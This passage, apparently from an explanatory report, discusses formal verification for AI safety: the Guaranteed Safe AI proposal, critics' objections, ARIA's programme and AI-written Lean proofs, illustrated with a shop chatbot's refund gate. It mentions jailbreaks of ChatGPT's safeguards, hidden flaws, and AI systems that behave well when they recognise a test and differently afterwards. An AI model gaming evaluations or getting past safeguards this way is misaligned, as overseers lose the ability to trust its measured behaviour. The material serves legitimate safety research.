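The theorem is also about the worst prompt someone could write, and customers returning shoes don't write prompts like that. Some prompt could trigger a bad behaviour that still occurs less than once in a million ordinary conversations. The theorem doesn't cover safeguards outside the model, such as permission gates, which don't depend on what the model has read, and limits on message length. A length limit would in theory block the attack, but a limit of four sentences would also block many customers.

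People have repeatedly tricked language models in practice, so the conclusion is plausible even if the assumptions are only roughly true. A manager who adds "never reveal another customer's details" to the system prompt should expect the line to lower the rate of disclosures but not to stop a determined attacker.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove things about the effects of AI systems, even if they can never prove much about the networks themselves. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

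A *guaranteed safe* system in their sense has three parts besides the AI itself. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would give:

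| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written formal rules for all important harms |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Testers can also miss a flaw that someone has hidden on purpose, and a system that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. In the 1870s, about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. They think that AI in safety-critical uses needs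 a similar move from trial and error to calculation.

They also answer the problem of size by pointing out that the verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the network that produced it. Checking an output against a model of the world may be much easier than explaining how the network found it, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than the skill of a strong player.

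A guarantee about checked outputs doesn't depend on how the system produced them, so it still holds after any edit to the prompt, or even a change of model. The shop's gate is a modest example. Its specification is the permission policy, its world model is the assumption that the refund tool pays what the request states, and the gate checks each request. A reworded prompt could still make the agent ruder or less helpful, because the specification doesn't cover tone or helpfulness.

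Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and want the guarantee to reflect that. If the chance of an error in the world model is at most 0.1% per step, a system with a proof for 100 steps has at least a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of meeting its specification. Over 1,000 steps, that minimum falls to about 37%. Where people are too unpredictable to model accurately, the world model can allow for a range of possible actions, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. The system should also watch for signs that its world model is wrong and switch to a safe backup when it finds them.

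### What the critics object to

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes the most detailed case against the proposal. Its central point is that proofs apply to symbols, but AI systems act in a world that nobody has fully described in symbols. For example, engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so most of the risk would remain even with perfect software.

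The essay then considers what a world model would need in order to show that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. In 2022, researchers could simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody could supply the starting data either. Mapping a millionth of one human brain took Google's researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes. Disinformation may be an even harder case, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read a reply, or in what context.

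Even a correct proof might be hard to use. A customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot check that they are using the chatbot the proof describes. The essay's author concludes that any such proof about a physical system would need to be backed by continuous inspection, and that AI companies are unlikely to accept this.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that developers who verify a system against a world model still have to persuade everyone that the model matches reality. The speaker would prefer them to spend that time listing the harms they fear and explaining why each one would or wouldn't happen. He thinks verification should be one of several methods and likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but he doubts that such software can outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

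Defenders of the proposal reply that critics attack its most ambitious form. A reader's response to the Alignment Forum essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues list narrower goals, such as DNA machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. A machine could do that by comparing each order with a list, without simulating anyone's cells. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI system that verifies that the risk of any harmful application of a given sequence stays below a limit, and the essay's objections fully apply to that system.

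Dalrymple and colleagues reply more broadly that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so if such systems become dangerous, good world models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because a system may predict the world well without anyone being able to turn its knowledge into a model that people can inspect and a verifier can use.

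For the shop, the strength of the critics' objections depends on what the specification is about. They barely apply to a limit on refund requests, because a request is already a set of symbols, but they are strong against a promise that no reply will ever upset a customer.

The main funded programme for this research, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed direction. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI systems for the work because general models were gaining the necessary skills anyway. The programme had also aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.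 The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write and check proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application.

### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the work needed to write proofs was a strong reason not to rely on them. The machine-checked proofs for Cedar's analyses took about three times as long to write as the programs they cover. AI systems now write proofs in quantity. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs rewrote zlib, a widely used file compression program, in the Lean language and proved the new version correct for every possible input. Anthropic has produced a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

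Nobody has to read 13 million lines to trust the result, because a small program, the *kernel*, checks every step. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or how many attempts failed first, so proofs can become easy to produce without becoming unreliable.

However, the kernel and the software around it must be correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made it accept a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. De Moura notes that people can export Lean proofs and check them with independent programs, which makes a single bug much less likely to go unnoticed.

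*Who Watches the Watchers* describes another test, in which a researcher had a Claude agent look for faults in the compression program itself by running it 105 million times over a weekend on automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find two faults in code the proofs did not cover: a memory fault in the Lean software that runs the program, and a way to crash the part that reads archive files.

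A theorem can also fall short of what people wanted to prove. An obvious property to prove about a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have that property. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, warns that a proof checker can approve the wrong theorem if someone has mistranslated the original statement. Similarly, 19 wrong permission policies in AutoCedar passed all of the solver's checks because the checks were wrong.

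Proofs that take little effort to write should make several forecasts in this field easier to get. After every edit to a permission policy, an AI could prove again that the policy never lets secret data out, as a language model already did for Tether. An AI could also try to prove one of the assumptions behind every permission check, that each tool does only what it declares. For the shop's refund tool, it might prove that the code sends exactly one payment request, for the approved amount. The proof would still assume that the bank's systems handle the request correctly.

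Rewording a prompt is different because faster proof-writing removes none of the obstacles that stalled the proof about "Keep replies under 100 words". Nobody could say which set of conversations the proof should cover or which replies count as failures, and errors build up over a long calculation. AI systems might help by discovering how large models work, which would allow more proofs like those researchers have found for the number-picking transformers, but that is still a hope.

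Whether specifications and world models will also become easy to produce is an open question. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing and criticising specifications and finding cases where two candidates disagree. The Alignment Forum essay's author grants that AI will probably speed up proving but sees little evidence that it will do the same for modelling the world. The sceptics have some support in the fact that a program can check a proof but can't check whether a specification captures what people want. An AI can safely try thousands of proofs because the kernel rejects wrong ones at once, but it has no such check for specifications.

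Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to read with care. Her programme is funding ways to help them, such as showing them unexpected cases that a draft specification would allow. A shop manager who learns that a refund rule would also cover gift cards can decide whether it should.
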